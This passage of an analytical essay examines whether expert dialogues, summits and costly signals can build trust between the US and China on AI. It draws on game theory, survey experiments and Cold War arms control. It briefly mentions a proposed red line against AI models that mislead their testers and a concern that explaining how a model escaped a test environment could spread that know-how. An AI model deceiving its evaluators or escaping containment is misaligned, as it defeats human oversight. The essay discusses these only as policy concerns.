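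The scientists have access to people in power. Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his work as a teacher and researcher. The letter shows that Yao is well regarded, but it isn't evidence that he changed Chinese policy on AI.

### Fourteen rounds in neutral countries

The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has a stronger claim to influence because its participants know their governments better. In July 2019, the Tsinghua centre held a session on AI at its annual peace forum, and Brookings asked the centre's chair, a former vice foreign minister, about starting a dialogue. The two teams first met that October. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

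Several participants described their methods in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). They published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, the teams exchanged memos, including some on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, thought those memos were among the most useful things the teams did.

He reasons that if American planners believe Chinese engineers don't understand how AI weapons go wrong, they will expect China to deploy such weapons early and without safeguards. They may then cut corners to keep up. Chinese planners can make the same mistake about Americans. Once each team had read the other's account of how the technology fails, neither could argue that its counterparts were too ignorant to be careful. The effect would be larger if the memos reached the planners, but nobody on the panel claimed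 that they had.

The teams also played out imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of them, wrote her scenarios so that players couldn't tell which country's system had caused the accident. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. One of the first scenarios combined AI with the use of nuclear weapons, a subject she had doubted the group was ready for. But people who would have recited official positions in an ordinary meeting could discuss the subject when it involved a fictional country.

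Participants disagree about whether these exchanges have produced trust. Meserole spoke of building high trust inside a low-trust environment, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thought the experts had come to trust one another. R. David Edelman, an American participant, told Brookings that the dialogue took place "in a context not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". They are probably describing different relationships, since two scholars who have met for six years may trust each other personally without expecting that to change how their governments see each other.

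### Which ideas reached the governments?

Participants in unofficial talks sometimes describe them as preparation for official agreements. That is true only if an idea came up in the talks before the governments adopted it and someone passed it on to an official who could use it.

Human control of nuclear weapons is the most promising case. By April 2024 the two teams had agreed that people, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use them, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Biden and Xi affirmed much the same principle in Lima seven months later. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, later said the group was proud that the presidents had endorsed it.

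Kahl was careful not to say that the dialogue caused the Lima statement. On the American side, the idea of keeping humans involved in nuclear decisions may well have passed from the government to the experts. Kahl was the Pentagon's top policy official in 2022, when the Biden administration made it official policy, and he joined the unofficial talks later. The policy was at least 18 months old when the teams reported their agreement.

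The case that the dialogue had influence is stronger on the Chinese side, because China had no joint pledge with Washington before Lima. Chinese participants could have told their government that Americans took the idea seriously and weren't using it as a trap. But the Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao, writing in their June 2026 collection, praised the Lima consensus at some length without crediting the dialogue for it. He recommended using unofficial talks to discuss the next step, which might extend the principle to other strategic weapons.

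Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps pay for the dialogue, went further, saying that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". The timing fits, since the teams had published their definitions of AI terms in August 2024. But the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons contains no technical terms and doesn't mention AI, so it is hard to see why the presidents would have needed a glossary.

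The talks may also have helped to put AI on the leaders' agenda. DefenseScoop (2024) quoted a speaker who suggested that AI probably wouldn't have been among the seven results of the leaders' 2023 meeting without such contacts. The claim is plausible, since somebody has to propose agenda items and officials welcome a subject that outsiders have already explored. But Biden and Xi might have discussed AI anyway, because ChatGPT had come out the year before and nearly every government was discussing AI by then.

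The official meeting in Geneva in May 2024 suggests that the experts had not prepared the two governments for it. Brookings had just published a list of topics for the official talks, including attacks on critical infrastructure and help with making pathogens, and the two teams had by then been meeting for more than four years. Yet Ryan Hass, who leads Brookings' work on China, has called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", because the delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Evidently, either the experts had not passed on even a shared list of subjects, or the governments had ignored it.

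The incident channel has an unofficial precedent too. In an essay written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao proposed stronger communication channels for major AI incidents. Bessent made his proposal four months later. Between the two proposals, Wang Huning, one of the seven members of the Communist Party's top committee, received American delegates to a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing in August, and they named AI among the risks the two countries should guard against, according to Xinhua's *China's top political advisor meets U.S. delegates* (2026).

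So the idea could have reached Treasury officials this way. But several American think tanks were proposing similar channels at the time, and the officials could have thought of one themselves because hotlines are an obvious model. As with Lima, the available testimony comes from people who took part in unofficial talks. No serving official in either government appears to have publicly named such a meeting as the source of an AI agreement.

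### What Pugwash managed

Scientists in the Cold War faced the same doubts about their influence, and historians have had longer to look for evidence of it. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. They included seven Americans, three Soviets and one Chinese physicist, Zhou Peiyuan. The meeting began a series that continues today and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

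In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to detect secret underground nuclear tests. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed that each country install sealed, automatic earthquake detectors on its own territory for the other to check. In December, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered President John F. Kennedy three such stations, but the governments still disagreed about how many inspections to allow. In 1963 they settled for a treaty that permitted underground tests, which made the detectors unnecessary.

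Another idea took much longer to gain acceptance. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Many Soviets found this absurd, since a defence kills nobody. The Soviet premier, Kosygin, still rejected the argument when McNamara made it in 1967, but five years later his government signed a treaty limiting missile defences. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet sources and interviews to argue that contacts between scientists had helped to change minds in Moscow. The defences' poor performance and high cost must have helped as well.

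Historians can trace these ideas because they were unusual and left a record. A September proposal for sealed detectors followed by a December offer of them is strong evidence of a connection. Human control of nuclear weapons is a much more common idea, so its appearance in both a Brookings article and a presidential statement is weaker evidence. It would be stronger evidence if the two governments adopted the scientists' fifth red line, on models that mislead their testers.

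The participants also differed. Some of the scientists at Pugwash had designed nuclear weapons or advised the governments that owned them. Most participants in unofficial AI talks have been specialists in foreign policy or military affairs, with few scientists or people from industry, as China-US Focus has complained. The criticism doesn't apply to the scientists who wrote the red lines, but the shortage of people from industry is a real gap because companies have the most capable systems.

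Bringing in more company researchers would create another problem. Guest and Williams warn that such talks could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous capabilities, or reveal how far a company or country has progressed. An engineer who explains how a model escaped from a test environment may also be teaching the other side how to build one that can. Physicists at Pugwash could discuss earthquake detectors without revealing how to design a bomb, but it is less clear that anyone can explain how to test an AI system for hacking ability without revealing something useful about hacking.

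The scientists' proposal for earthquake detectors had another advantage because it went to American and Soviet diplomats who had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958. For most of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue's existence, there were no official AI talks where its ideas could be considered. Kyle Chan of Brookings argued in October 2026 that official talks matter because they give people in China a "green light from the top" to engage (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). The presidents have now given that signal, but it isn't clear which officials would receive the experts' next proposal.

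## How could a meeting give a rival a reason for trust?

Some experts in the unofficial talks came to trust one another over years of meetings, but presidents have only hours together, and each has to judge the other's whole government. Political scientists treat this kind of trust as one side's estimate of the probability that the other would rather cooperate than take advantage. A meeting should raise that estimate only if the other side does something there that an untrustworthy government would have been less willing to do.

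A warm welcome usually doesn't give a rival a reason for trust. On 19 November Xi broke with protocol to greet Trump at Shenzhen airport, where the two men hugged. Trump called the gesture "a big win" before the talks had begun, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). But a Chinese leader would have gone to the airport whether he wanted to make AI safer or only wanted to keep Trump talking while China caught up.

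### What a listener can learn from cheap talk

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is sincere. Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker has no reason to lie. For example, a driver gains nothing by signaling left and then turning right. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. The speaker can reveal everything he knows when both sides want the same thing, but the listener can learn nothing from him when one side's gain is always the other's loss.

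The interests of the United States and China partly overlap. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled that situation with a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and a receiver who then takes an action that affects them both. They proved that the sender will divide the possible facts into ranges and reveal only which range the truth falls in. The closer the two sides' interests, the more ranges the sender can use.

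Suppose an AI incident in China has a severity between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only Beijing knows the value. Washington wants the strength of its response to equal the severity, while Beijing always wants a response 0.1 milder. In the standard version of the model, Beijing can credibly send only two messages, "minor" for anything below 0.7 and "serious" for anything above it. Washington responds to each with the middle of the range, which is 0.35 for "minor" and 0.85 for "serious". The cutoff is 0.7 because at that severity Beijing wants a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both. Any finer scale would give Beijing a reason to understate the severity, and Washington would stop believing its reports. If the gap between the two sides grew from 0.1 to 0.25, Beijing could not credibly send even these two messages.

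The same problem would affect the shared severity scale that Yuyuan Tantian proposed for the incident channel. Diplomats could easily agree on five grades, but if officials expected an angry reaction to the top three, they would probably use only two. Washington could make a finer scale believable by responding calmly to honest reports, because that would narrow the gap between what the two sides want.

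In *Long Cheap Talk*, Aumann and Hart (2003) proved that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message can, even if only one side has anything to reveal. This is a modest argument for meeting often.

Statements that commit a government to nothing are least informative about the most important question, whether that government wants safety or just wants its rival to slow down. A government that planned to race ahead in secret would have good reason to give the same speech about human control as one that meant it.

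### The arithmetic of reassurance

The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) found in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that suspicious states can reassure each other if trustworthy states will take bigger risks for the sake of cooperation than untrustworthy ones. In his model, a sincere state prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of the other side, while an insincere state prefers to take advantage. Each state knows whether it is sincere but not whether its rival is.

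In an invented example, a sincere state values mutual cooperation at 4, exploiting a cooperative rival at 3, mutual hostility at 2 and being exploited at 0. Its trust, *t*, is the probability it assigns to its rival being sincere. If it cooperates, it gets 4 from a sincere rival and 0 from an insincere one, for an average of 4*t*. If it holds back, it gets 3 from a sincere rival and 2 from an insincere one, for an average of 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*), or 2 + *t*. Cooperating is at least as good when 4*t* ≥ 2 + *t*, so trust has to be at least 2/3. The threshold would be higher if even a sincere rival might hesitate.

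Now suppose trust starts at 1/2. Cooperating is worth 2 and holding back is worth 2.5, so a sincere state holds back. If its rival is also sincere and makes the same calculation, each gets 2 when both could have had 4 by cooperating. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

A statement that sincere and insincere rivals would both make gives a listener no reason for trust. If 50 of 100 possible rivals are sincere and all 100 would make the statement, a listener who hears it still puts the chance of sincerity at 50%.

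A gesture can build trust if sincere states are more likely to make it than insincere ones. Suppose 90% of sincere states and 30% of insincere ones would make it. Out of 50 states of each type, 45 sincere and 15 insincere states would make the gesture, so trust in a rival that makes it rises to 45/60, or 3/4. Cooperating is now worth 3 and holding back 2.75, so the state cooperates. If the rival could have made the gesture but didn't, trust would fall to 1/8, because only 5 of the 40 states that decline are sincere.

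If trust began at only 1/3, the same gesture would raise it to 60%, just short of the threshold. A second, equally informative gesture would raise it to 82%. Two very suspicious governments would therefore need a series of steps, and anyone who judged the first step by whether full cooperation followed would think it had failed.

### A photograph, a text and a halted deployment

The same method gives a rough idea of how much different summit results should change trust. The rates in this table are guesses, and trust starts at 50% in every row.

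| Gesture | Sincere states that would make it | Insincere states that would make it | Trust if it happens | Trust if the rival declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit photograph | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Vague joint text | 90% | 75% | 55% | 29% |
| Halted deployment | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

A photograph of the meeting gives a rival no reason for trust, because sincere and insincere leaders both want one. An insincere leader may want it even more if he hopes a friendly picture will delay the other side's next round of restrictions.

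The joint text does slightly better. Signing it would raise trust only to 55%, but refusing to sign would lower it to 29%, because few sincere governments would refuse something so undemanding. This may be one reason why governments keep negotiating texts from which they expect little.

For the halted deployment, suppose China has built a squadron of drone boats that choose their own targets. After a summit, Beijing announces that it will keep them in port for a year, and American satellites can see them there. This would be a costly signal, an act that a sincere state is more willing to carry out than an insincere one. Some sincere governments would still refuse for fear of falling behind, so in the table only 60% of them halt deployment.

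American analysts would still have to ask why the boats were in port, because a halt is more convincing when the system obviously works. If the navigation software had a serious fault, many insincere governments would also keep the boats in port and present the repairs as restraint. If that raised the share of insincere governments that halt from 10% to 30%, trust would reach only 67%, right at the threshold.

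The same logic applies to hostile acts. A US rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that the Chinese see such moves as "a natural part of the relationship". If Beijing expects every American government to tighten chip controls, whether or not that government wants safer AI, it learns little from another restriction about which kind of government it is facing.

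Shen also said that China had learned to keep its promises only step by step. That fits the advice to build trust in stages, and it limits the loss if the other side cheats. But an insincere state would behave the same way at first. AsiaOne reported that by late November China was on course to meet its soybean pledge for 2026 but had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it had promised. American officials could interpret that as caution or as bad faith.

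### Promises in front of an audience

A leader's statement can give a rival a reason for trust if going back on it would hurt the leader. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a leader can back up a statement. He can sink costs, which means using up resources at once, for example by mobilising troops. Or he can tie his hands by making a public commitment that people at home will punish him for abandoning. This punishment is called an audience cost.

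Michael Tomz tested whether voters punish leaders who make a threat and don't carry it out. In an experiment published in 2007, he asked 1,127 American adults about a president's response to one country invading another. In one version, the president stays out from the beginning. In the other, he threatens to drive the invader back but then stays out too. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president had made the threat.

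An AI agreement is a promise of restraint, so a more relevant experiment is one by Jack Levy and three colleagues (2015), which described a president who promised to stay out of a foreign conflict and then entered it. He lost support, though less than a president who backed down from a threat. Voters apparently dislike inconsistency in either direction, but they are more forgiving when a leader turns out to be tougher than he promised. This is a problem for arms control, because breaking an arms control promise usually means acting tougher than promised.

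Participants in both experiments also got a clear statement that the president had broken his word. Voters are unlikely to get one about an AI promise. Bessent's phrase "major military actions", for example, is loose enough for a president to deny having broken his word. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders seldom make explicit threats that would trap them, because they like to keep their options open. The vague wording of 2026 likewise leaves Trump and Xi their options, which makes it harder for anyone else to rely on.

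The audiences are different too. Chinese voters can't remove Xi, though senior party members and officers might resent a leader who embarrassed the country. They would probably be more upset if he gave way to Washington than if he abandoned a promise of restraint. Many Americans might also approve if Trump broke an agreement with China and blamed Beijing. A rival should therefore give little weight to audience costs in this case unless the promise is precise and somebody powerful at home wants it kept. A law passed by Congress would meet both conditions better than a promise made in a television interview.

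### Reassurance in a laboratory

Critics of Kydd's optimism include the offensive realists, a school of international relations scholars who argue that no government can be sure of another's intentions, so each must assume the worst. They say a gesture dangerous enough to deter an insincere state would also deter a nervous sincere one, so a sincere state will make only gestures that an insincere state would make too.

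Kydd argues that some stakes are always low enough for a sincere state to risk cooperating and high enough for an insincere one to prefer cheating. This is because both types lose equally if a rival exploits them, but only the insincere type also gives up something it wants by cooperating. More suspicious states just need to start with lower stakes.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this claim by having 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play a two-round game for money. The computer paired players at random and secretly made each one sincere or insincere. In the final round, sincere players earned the most, $1, if both players cooperated, while insincere players earned $1 by exploiting a cooperative partner. Everyone knew the odds that their partner was sincere, which were one in three, one in two or two in three. The researchers varied the first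 round's stakes from a fifth of the final round's to twice as much.

The results moved in the direction the theory predicted. Sincere players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first-round stakes were lowest, so cooperation revealed little about whether a player was sincere. Their share rose to nearly 85% at the highest stakes, but far fewer players risked cooperating. Pairs of sincere players did best in the final round when the first-round stakes had been moderate.

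Sincere pairs still did much worse than the theory predicts. With all levels of starting trust combined, their success rate peaked at just over 40%. Even when each player had a two-in-three chance of a sincere partner, the best rate was 54%. When that chance was one in three, sincere pairs failed 60% to 80% of the time at middling stakes. These results contradict Kydd's claim that states can reassure each other however suspicious they are at first.

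Excessive pessimism seems to explain part of the failure. In situations where a sincere player should have cooperated in the first round, players held back 43% of the time. Those who held back also learned less. After seeing their partner cooperate, they raised their trust by an average of 19 points, compared with 25 for those who had cooperated, and they guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79%. In one set of conditions with high starting trust, holding back also earned less money, an average of 65 cents compared with 91 for cooperating.

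These percentages don't predict how Washington and Beijing would behave. The players were students who risked about a dollar and never met or spoke to their partners, so the experiment also can't show whether meeting would have helped them. But the rules were clear, the odds were known and each move was visible, which made trust easier to build than it would be between two governments developing secret software.

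The finding about stakes is the most useful for AI talks. Swapping published methods for testing models, like the exchange Bessent suggested in November, risks so little that even an insincere government would join in. A halt to training the most powerful models would reveal a lot about a government's sincerity, but neither government is likely to risk it first. A step with moderate risk would be more promising, such as an incident warning detailed enough to reveal a useful secret but not enough to lose the sender its lead.

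### Who believes a costly gesture?

People draw different conclusions from the same gesture, although the simple model assumes they don't. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Those who needed reassurance least changed their beliefs most in response to costly signals, so the signals widened the gap between trusting and suspicious people.

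If China kept its drone boats in port, American supporters of the AI dialogue would probably take this as proof that the talks worked, but sceptics in Congress might conclude that the boats were defective or that China had better ones elsewhere. Beijing would have given up using the boats and convinced mainly people who already supported the talks.

The sender's reputation matters too. Politicians often say that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that a leader with a record of hostility can make peace without looking weak. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested this idea in survey experiments. According to a summary from PoliSciData, they found that hawks, leaders with a reputation for favouring force, have an advantage at home when they approach a rival, even if the approach fails. Voters tend to assume that a hawk who chooses diplomacy is a moderate with good reasons.

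The same two researchers then studied how people in the rival country would react. In April and May 2021, they asked two groups of Americans (2,389 and 2,186 people) to imagine a Russian president who closes military bases in the Arctic. Some read that he was known for preferring military solutions, and others that he preferred diplomacy.

In the version where the United States was stronger in the Arctic, Russia closed one of its seven bases. About 30% of respondents wanted to close American bases in return if the Russian leader was a hawk, and about 46% if he was a dove. They were 31 percentage points more likely to think the dove wanted peace, although both leaders had done the same thing. A hawk may therefore find it easier to win support at home for a concession than to convince the other country that he means it.

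The researchers expected larger gestures to reduce the hawk's disadvantage, but they found no significant reduction. Larger gestures did make people more willing to respond in the version where Russia was stronger. Only 18% wanted to respond when Russia closed one of its nine bases, because it would still have been ahead, compared with 44% when it closed seven.

Trump wants to preserve America's lead in AI. If Chinese officials think as these Americans did, they will offer little in return for a small concession that leaves that lead intact, even if they believe the concession is sincere. But the surveys covered only Americans reacting to an invented leader, and military bases are much easier to count than AI capabilities.

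Visits can also change how the public feels about a foreign country. Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Kelly Matush (2021) studied 86 visits by leaders to 38 countries. They compared the answers of people polled just before a visit began with those of people polled just after, 32,456 people in all. Approval of the visitors rose, and the effect didn't vanish immediately. It was larger when the news media covered the visitor's public events.

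The pictures from Shenzhen, where the two men held hands by Ng's account, may have improved some Chinese viewers' opinion of the United States. But approving of a country is not the same as trusting it, and television viewers don't decide how China's armed forces use AI. The practical benefit would be indirect, because a leader whose public has warmed to a rival risks less political backlash by making a concession. According to the theory of costly signals, that lower risk would also make the concession slightly less convincing.

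### Reading the other leader's face

Leaders often believe they learn something in a meeting that they could not learn from a list of concessions. In *The Personal Touch*, Hall and Yarhi-Milo argue that leaders rely to an important extent on personal impressions and treat them as credible evidence of sincerity. If that is right, the theory of costly signals leaves out much of what happens at a summit.

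In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), Nicholas Wheeler argues that a personal bond can come before any costly signal and determine how a leader interprets it. A suspicious president looks for the trick in a concession, but he may recognise it as a real offer once he has come to trust his counterpart. Marcus Holmes draws on neuroscience in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018) to argue that people partly simulate the intentions of those they are watching, and that facial expressions and tone of voice reveal information that a diplomatic letter would hide.

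But leaders also feel sure when they are wrong. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, did what advocates of personal diplomacy recommend when he met Hitler in September 1938. He wrote to his sister afterwards that Hitler had seemed "a man who could be relied upon". The meeting had made him more confident in his judgment of Hitler, even though he understood him less well than before. Germany occupied Prague six months later.

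The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined the results of experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether someone was lying. The participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies.

Suppose a president starts with 50% trust in his counterpart and comes home from a meeting convinced that the other leader was honest. If he judges honesty as well as the average person in those experiments, he would be convinced by 61% of honest leaders and 53% of dishonest ones. His conviction is therefore weak evidence, and it should raise his trust only to about 53.5%, far below the 67% he needs in the earlier calculation.

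Wheeler and Holmes could fairly reply that most of those experiments involved brief encounters with strangers. Trump and Xi have known each other since 2017, so each has been able to compare the other's words with what followed. But then trust would depend mainly on the record of kept promises, which a leader can follow without a meeting.

Personal trust is also limited in the case of AI because neither president knows what every laboratory and military unit in his country is doing. A president could judge his counterpart perfectly and still be wrong about the country. If a general had connected an untested system to a missile battery without telling anyone, his president could sincerely deny it.

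### Reagan and Gorbachev

Supporters of personal diplomacy most often cite Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who met five times between November 1985 and December 1988. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983. At their first meeting, in Geneva, they talked for a time without their advisers. They declared in a joint statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In Red Square in May 1988, a reporter asked Reagan whether he still thought he was in an evil empire. Reagan said no, he had been talking about another time.

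Wheeler attributes much of that change to the bond the two leaders formed at these meetings. The Reykjavik meeting in October 1986 is evidence for his view. The leaders discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, which alarmed many of their own officials and allies. They left without an agreement because Reagan wouldn't give up his planned missile defences, but neither would have gone so far with someone he regarded as a cheat.

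Less encouragingly, any trust that Geneva created had not changed American policy six months later. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and kept extending the halt, but American officials dismissed it as propaganda and the United States went on testing. In May 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe the limits of an earlier arms treaty.

The larger changes came after Gorbachev had made more substantial concessions. In December 1987, he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and let American inspectors into Soviet bases. Soviet troops began leaving Afghanistan in May 1988, two weeks before Reagan stood in Red Square and took back his remark. That December, Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men. Kydd attributes the end of the Cold War largely to actions like these,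 which a Soviet leader who planned to expand would have been reluctant to take.

The sequence of events alone can't settle this argument, because the meetings and the concessions overlapped. Gorbachev may have made concessions because he had come to believe that Reagan wouldn't exploit them, or Reagan might have believed in the concessions even if the two had never met. The record suggests that friendly meetings weren't enough by themselves.

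Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth have explained Gorbachev's behaviour differently, arguing that the Soviet Union retreated because economic decline meant it could no longer afford its position. If so, even an insincere Soviet leader might have cut the army to save money, and the cuts should have reassured Americans less. This objection applies particularly to the withdrawal from Afghanistan, because the war was expensive. Letting foreign inspectors into military bases saves no money, so it is better evidence of sincerity.

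Americans may eventually have believed Gorbachev because of what he risked at home. In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen examined nine Soviet attempts at reassurance during the Cold War. He concluded that American policymakers believed a signal when its senders had made themselves politically vulnerable, so that they would suffer personally if it failed. Gorbachev cut the forces of generals who could hurt him, and in August 1991 his own defence minister joined a coup against him.

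Neither president had taken a comparable risk for the AI talks by early December 2026. The incident channel has no obvious opponents in either capital. If Trump offered to relax some chip controls in return for a stronger commitment on military AI, he would anger members of both parties in Congress, which would give Beijing a better reason to think he meant it.

### Presidents and their intelligence agencies

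A president who trusts his counterpart still has to work with advisers who may not. Keren Yarhi-Milo studied this problem in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), using British assessments of Nazi Germany and American assessments of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. Leaders gave great weight to vivid information, above all from their own meetings, and to whatever fitted their existing beliefs. Intelligence agencies judged intentions mainly by the adversary's military forces, because they had the staff and equipment to count them. The agencies were slower than Reagan to change their minds about Gorbachev.

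AI could widen this gap. After a summit, an American president may remember a frank conversation about human control. His intelligence agencies can't see whether China is keeping a promise about software, so they will probably concentrate on what they can see, such as new data centres and chip purchases. These will keep growing whether or not China intends to honour the promise, because the same chips run hospital scanners and missile guidance. The president may then come to trust China more while his agencies trust it less, though neither will have evidence that shows whether China will keep its promise.

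Beijing faces the same problem. If Trump convinced Xi in private that he wanted to prevent accidents, Chinese analysts would still see American companies building the largest computing sites in the world. The analysts would have to explain to Xi why the construction should matter less than the impression he formed of Trump in an hour.

### Costly signals in AI

In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, applied signalling theory to AI in its study *Decoding Intentions*. The study expanded Fearon's two types of cost to four.

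- **Tied hands:** A government makes a public commitment, for example to test its models, and would pay a price for abandoning it.
- **Sunk costs:** It spends money or effort at the start, perhaps on testing facilities or a licensing system.
- **Instalment costs:** It accepts a cost that continues into the future, such as regular accounting for the AI chips in its data centres.
- **Reducible costs:** It pays at the start but can recover some of the cost later, depending on what it does. Investment in models whose reasoning people can understand is one example.

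Quek introduced the last two in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* and tested all four in experiments. Each made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs also worked when the cost was low. That makes sense if an honest sender expects to recover its money. For example, a government that spent heavily on understandable models would recover some of the cost if it meant to supervise them, but would have slowed its own laboratories without any benefit if it only wanted to look responsible.

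Public commitments meant to tie a government's hands look weaker in practice than in theory. CSET gives policy statements and votes in international bodies as examples, but these bind a government only if somebody punishes it for changing its mind. When the United States turned against UN resolutions on military AI in 2025, the reversal caused Trump no visible trouble at home. Chinese officials would have been wrong to treat the previous year's US vote as binding.

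Private companies make a government's intentions harder to judge. The study's best-known example concerns Anthropic, which had its Claude model ready in 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up a commercial race. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The delay was expensive, so it was good evidence of the company's intentions at the time. But it revealed almost nothing about the US government, which hadn't asked for it. It would have been a serious mistake for a Chinese analyst to treat the delay as American policy, or for an American to assume that Beijing had approved everything a company in Hangzhou did.

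A government can turn a company's restraint into its own signal by requiring that restraint and accepting the company's complaints. For example, Washington could order American laboratories to delay powerful models until they pass a test for hacking ability, and publish the rule and the names of the models it delayed. The companies would lose revenue, the president would lose some political support, and Beijing could see the policy in action. The rule would also protect American banks even if China did nothing in return, so a sincere government would have less to fear from going first.

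## Have earlier agreements between rival powers lasted?

A single gesture that requires a real sacrifice can change what a rival believes, but an agreement has to keep working after the leaders who made it have left. The United States and the Soviet Union kept two agreements through decades of hostility, but the Soviet Union secretly broke a third on a huge scale. The record between the United States and China is shorter and weaker. It includes military talks that China cut off, a promise about hacking that the United States says China broke, and climate targets that only China is meeting.

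### The test ban

In the 1950s, nuclear tests in the open air spread radioactive fallout around the world, and researchers found traces of it in children's teeth. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. But they had not signed a treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. Within two months it had set off the largest bomb ever detonated, at 50 megatons.

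The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy died that November and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from office in October 1964, but their successors kept the treaty. Each country could check on the others without asking permission, because an explosion in the air gives off a flash and a pressure wave and leaves debris that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away.

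The treaty was also fairly easy to keep, because it allowed underground tests. The United States carried out about twice as many nuclear tests after signing as before. A few American and Soviet tests leaked radioactive material across a border, which the treaty forbids. The two governments complained to each other about the leaks, but neither withdrew over them.

China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and denounced it as an attempt to protect the nuclear powers' monopoly. It exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and continued testing above ground until 1980. The ban therefore held among countries that had already learned a great deal from above-ground tests, but it did not stop China, which had not yet tested a bomb when the treaty was signed.

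### Two navies that kept meeting

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other at close range and sometimes collided. In May 1967, Soviet destroyers scraped the American destroyer *Walker* on two successive days. Washington proposed talks in 1968 and Moscow accepted in 1970. The negotiators needed only two sessions of nine days each to reach an agreement. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, explains that they were naval staff discussing a practical problem away from political attention.

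The US navy secretary and the head of the Soviet navy signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement during President Richard Nixon's visit to Moscow in May 1972. The agreement barred crews from simulating attacks on each other, for example by aiming guns or fire-control radar. According to a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides also agreed to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, to share information about incidents through naval attachés, and to meet every year to review how the agreement was working.

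In 1980, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review meeting in Moscow. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and in April the Americans had complained of eight incidents involving the *Harlan County*, a landing ship that was observing a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against a postponement because Moscow might call it a breach and the review was the proper place to complain about the *Harlan County*. The Americans attended the meeting.

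The Americans showed their displeasure by scaling back the entertainment. Soviet delegates had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 their hosts took them to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. This seems a sensible way to punish a rival, since it did not harm the agreement. The longest delay came in 1985, when the Americans postponed the review for six months after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany.

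The meetings also changed how crews behaved. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that some kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them, and that his pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers. Meeting in private helped. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes an American diplomat who heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promise to punish him.

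The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?* is more sceptical, arguing that both governments wanted to reduce incidents only in ways that suited their strategies, and that the agreement did not ease tension between them. That is probably true, but the negotiators were trying to prevent collisions, which they could do without ending the Cold War.

The agreement outlasted the Soviet Union and was still in force after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A Russian officer told the OSCE, a European security organisation, that Russia has signed similar agreements with 13 other countries. Higher-level contacts were less durable. Washington and Moscow suspended them in autumn 2021 and agreed to restore them only in February 2026, CBS News reported.

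### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

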